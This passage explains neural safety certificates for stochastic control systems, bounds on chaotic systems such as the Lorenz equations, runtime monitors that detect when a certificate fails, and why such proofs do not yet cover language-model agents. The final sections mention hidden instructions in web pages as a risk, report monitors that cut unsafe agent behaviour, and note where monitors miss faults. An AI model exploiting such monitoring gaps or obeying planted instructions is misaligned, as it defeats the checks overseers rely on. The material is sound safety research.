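Finding a suitable function is the hard part. For systems without randomness, control engineers have long used a similar tool called a Lyapunov function. It is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and never rises along a trajectory. Vernade and colleagues say that constructing one is hard and takes skill and experience. Researchers have therefore begun to train neural networks for this purpose.

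Training alone doesn't produce a proof. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (Gill and Constantiescu, 2025) compared the Lyapunov functions that three algorithms learned for a simulated pendulum. All three functions rose at some states along the simulated trajectories, although the one from the paper's own method did so least often.

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a network to meet the conditions at sampled states. The verifier divides the whole state space into small cells and tests one point in each. To cover the rest of each cell, it requires a safety margin equal to the cell's size multiplied by a limit on how steeply the functions can change. If that limit is 50 and the cell's size is 0.001, the average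 of B must fall by at least 0.05 more than the conditions require.

If a cell fails only because the margin is too large, the verifier splits it into smaller cells. If the tested point itself breaks a condition, the verifier returns that point to the learner as a counterexample. The learner then adjusts both the certificate and the policy, so the policy that passes may differ from the original.

High-probability guarantees are difficult to obtain because they need steep functions. These certificates are scaled to be at most 1 at the start and at least β in unsafe states, which limits the probability of failure to 1/β. A 99.9999 per cent guarantee therefore needs a function that rises from 1 to a million. Badings and colleagues instead train the logarithm of the function, which needs to rise only from 0 to about 14.

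On four tasks with two state variables, they proved a 99.9999 per cent probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state. Average proof times ranged from 42 to 175 seconds. On a task with four variables, they proved a probability of 99.99 per cent within 90 minutes, but only for five of ten seeds.

In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) build the check on each cell into the training, so the certificate is valid as soon as the training error reaches zero. They tested how the computation required grows with the number of variables, using a family of noisy systems and a guarantee of 95 per cent.

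| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

They also trained a controller and a certificate together for a simulated tilt-rotor aircraft with three state variables, which took about 23 hours. A faster method checks a million random states instead of every cell, and handled ten variables in 94 seconds. This shows with very high confidence that the conditions hold everywhere except in a region containing at most about 0.013 per cent of the sampling distribution. But the guarantee is valid only if the conditions hold there too.

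Ordinary reinforcement learning might provide certificates as a by-product. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) start from the value function V, the expected total reward from each state. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each step it spends at a goal it never leaves, and the discount factor is 0.99. The highest possible value is then 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, so 100 − V is never negative. It falls as the agent approaches the goal, from 9.6 at ten steps away to 8.6 at nine.

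Abate and colleagues prove that this works for a wide range of goals if the policy is certain to achieve them. One version of the proof also requires the expected time to do so to be bounded. Their experiments used small grid worlds where they could calculate V exactly. A neural network only approximates V, so its output would still need checking.

### Bounding a chaotic system

A certificate can cover a chaotic system because it limits the region that the system visits and doesn't predict the path. Take May's insect equation with a = 3.8, which is also chaotic:

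x → 3.8x(1 − x).

The largest possible next value is 0.95, at x = 0.5. If x lies between 0.1805 and 0.95, the smallest possible next value is 3.8 · 0.95 · 0.05 = 0.1805. A population that starts in this range therefore always stays in it and never dies out. Its size is much harder to forecast, because the Lyapunov exponent is about 0.43, so an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to the size of the whole range in roughly 50 steps.

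For systems that change continuously, Goluskin (2018), in *Bounding extrema over global attractors using polynomial optimization*, looks for a function V and positive numbers λ and C for which

λ · dV/dt ≤ C − V

in every state. Solving this inequality gives

V(t) − C ≤ e^(−t/λ) · (V(0) − C),

so any excess of V over C shrinks exponentially. Every trajectory ends up in, or arbitrarily close to, the region where V is at most C.

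His first example is the Lorenz system, a famous chaotic model with three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

A rough bound is possible by hand. Let V = x² + y² + (z − 38)² and λ = 1/2. Then

V + λ · dV/dt = 1,444 − 9x² − (5/3)z² + (76/3)z,

which is never more than about 1,540. Every trajectory therefore ends up within about 39.3 units of the point (0, 0, 38). In ten units of time, any excess of V over C shrinks by a factor of e²⁰, or about 500 million. Over the same period, a small error in a forecast of the trajectory grows by a factor of more than 8,000, because the system's Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9.

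Goluskin uses a computer to search for better functions. The search uses polynomials and proves that an expression can't be negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The bounds he could check were accurate to at least three digits once the polynomials had degree four or six. *Finding extremal periodic orbits with polynomial optimisation* (2019) notes that related bounds on chaotic systems don't require solving the equations, so they may be easier to get than estimates from long simulations.

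Such a bound helps only if the region lies inside the safe set. Kong and colleagues required a noisy Lorenz system to keep every variable between −5.5 and 5.5. The rough bound isn't enough to prove this, and without control the system left that range. They trained a controller that steers the system to a small region around the origin, and proved in about four hours that it succeeds with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The origin is a resting point of the Lorenz equations, so the controlled system need not be chaotic.

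### When the model is wrong

All these certificates depend on a model of how the machine moves and how large the random disturbances are. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) test during operation whether a certificate still holds. In their example, a robot moves towards a target in steps of 0.01 and slips back by the same distance with probability 0.25, so its distance from the target should fall by 0.005 per step on average. A steeper slope may make slips more common, but a single slip isn't enough to show that it has.

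Their monitor places imaginary bets that the certificate will fall more slowly than it should. It starts with a wealth of 1 and raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 20. With a stake of one half, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the probability of a slip is 0.25, as assumed, the average factor is exactly 1, so the wealth doesn't rise on average. The chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm is then at most 5 per cent, by the earlier proof with B equal to the wealth divided by 20. If the true probability of a slip is 0.5, the monitor typically takes about 32 steps to raise an alarm.

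In a simulated building with 8 per cent more heat loss than the model assumed, the best version of the monitor raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median delay of 3,043 observations. When the extra heat loss was 12 per cent, the median delay was 732 observations. But when the researchers weakened another controller by 5 per cent, every version of the monitor failed to raise an alarm in more than half of the runs. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the certificate still holds, and an alarm may come too late to prevent harm.

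Another approach uses recorded trajectories instead of a model. In *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that a system is stable with a probability that rises towards 1 as the number and length of the trajectories increase. They assume that the system settles into a single long-run pattern at a certain minimum speed. Their result concerns the long-run average squared distance from the target, so it doesn't rule out the system passing through dangerous states on the way. They tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole.

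### What is missing for language-model agents

None of these methods yet gives a general safety guarantee for a language-model agent in an open world, because nobody has a reliable model of the environment or a formal definition of harm. No one knows the probability that a web page contains a hidden instruction, and attackers can change it. A certificate also needs a defined set of unsafe states to exclude. A programmer can easily formalise "never refund more than the order's value", but not "never mislead a customer".

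The number of variables is another obstacle. Dividing each of five variables into ten parts gives 100,000 cells. The smallest model in Jones's experiments has 896 numbers in each embedding, so the same division would give 10⁸⁹⁶ cells for a single token. Jones's proofs that three periodic cycles exist apply to loops with a fixed prompt and no tools or users.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) makes the problem manageable by describing each situation with a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. *ProbGuard* counts how often one situation leads to another in recorded runs and builds a finite model from those counts. While the agent works, a monitor uses this model to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

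In simulated household tasks, prompting the agent again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and the agent still completed 80 per cent as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with re-prompting. In driving tests, the monitor warned of violations up to 16 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms.

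These results are useful, but they don't prove that the agent is safe. Experts have to define the unsafe states and choose the facts that describe each situation. Suppose the robot may not leave a lit stove for more than ten minutes. If the model doesn't record how long the robot has been away, it treats absences of one minute and nine minutes as the same state. The probabilities are also estimates. In one model, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 recorded transitions, or 17 per cent. Even if the transitions were independent, the standard error would be nearly 3 percentage points.

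Stronger proofs are possible for the ordinary software around the language model. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentProof, a tool that checks safety rules against a graph of the agent's workflow. Such a check could show, for example, that every path to the refund tool passes through an approval step.

A spending limit works in a similar way. Suppose the payment software rejects any refund that would bring the day's total above 10,000 dollars. The agent then can't pay out more than that in a day, whatever text the model produces and however its random draws turn out. The proof doesn't depend on how the customers or the language model behave, but it does assume that the payment software works correctly and that the agent has no other way to move money. The agent can still pay the wrong customers until it reaches the limit.
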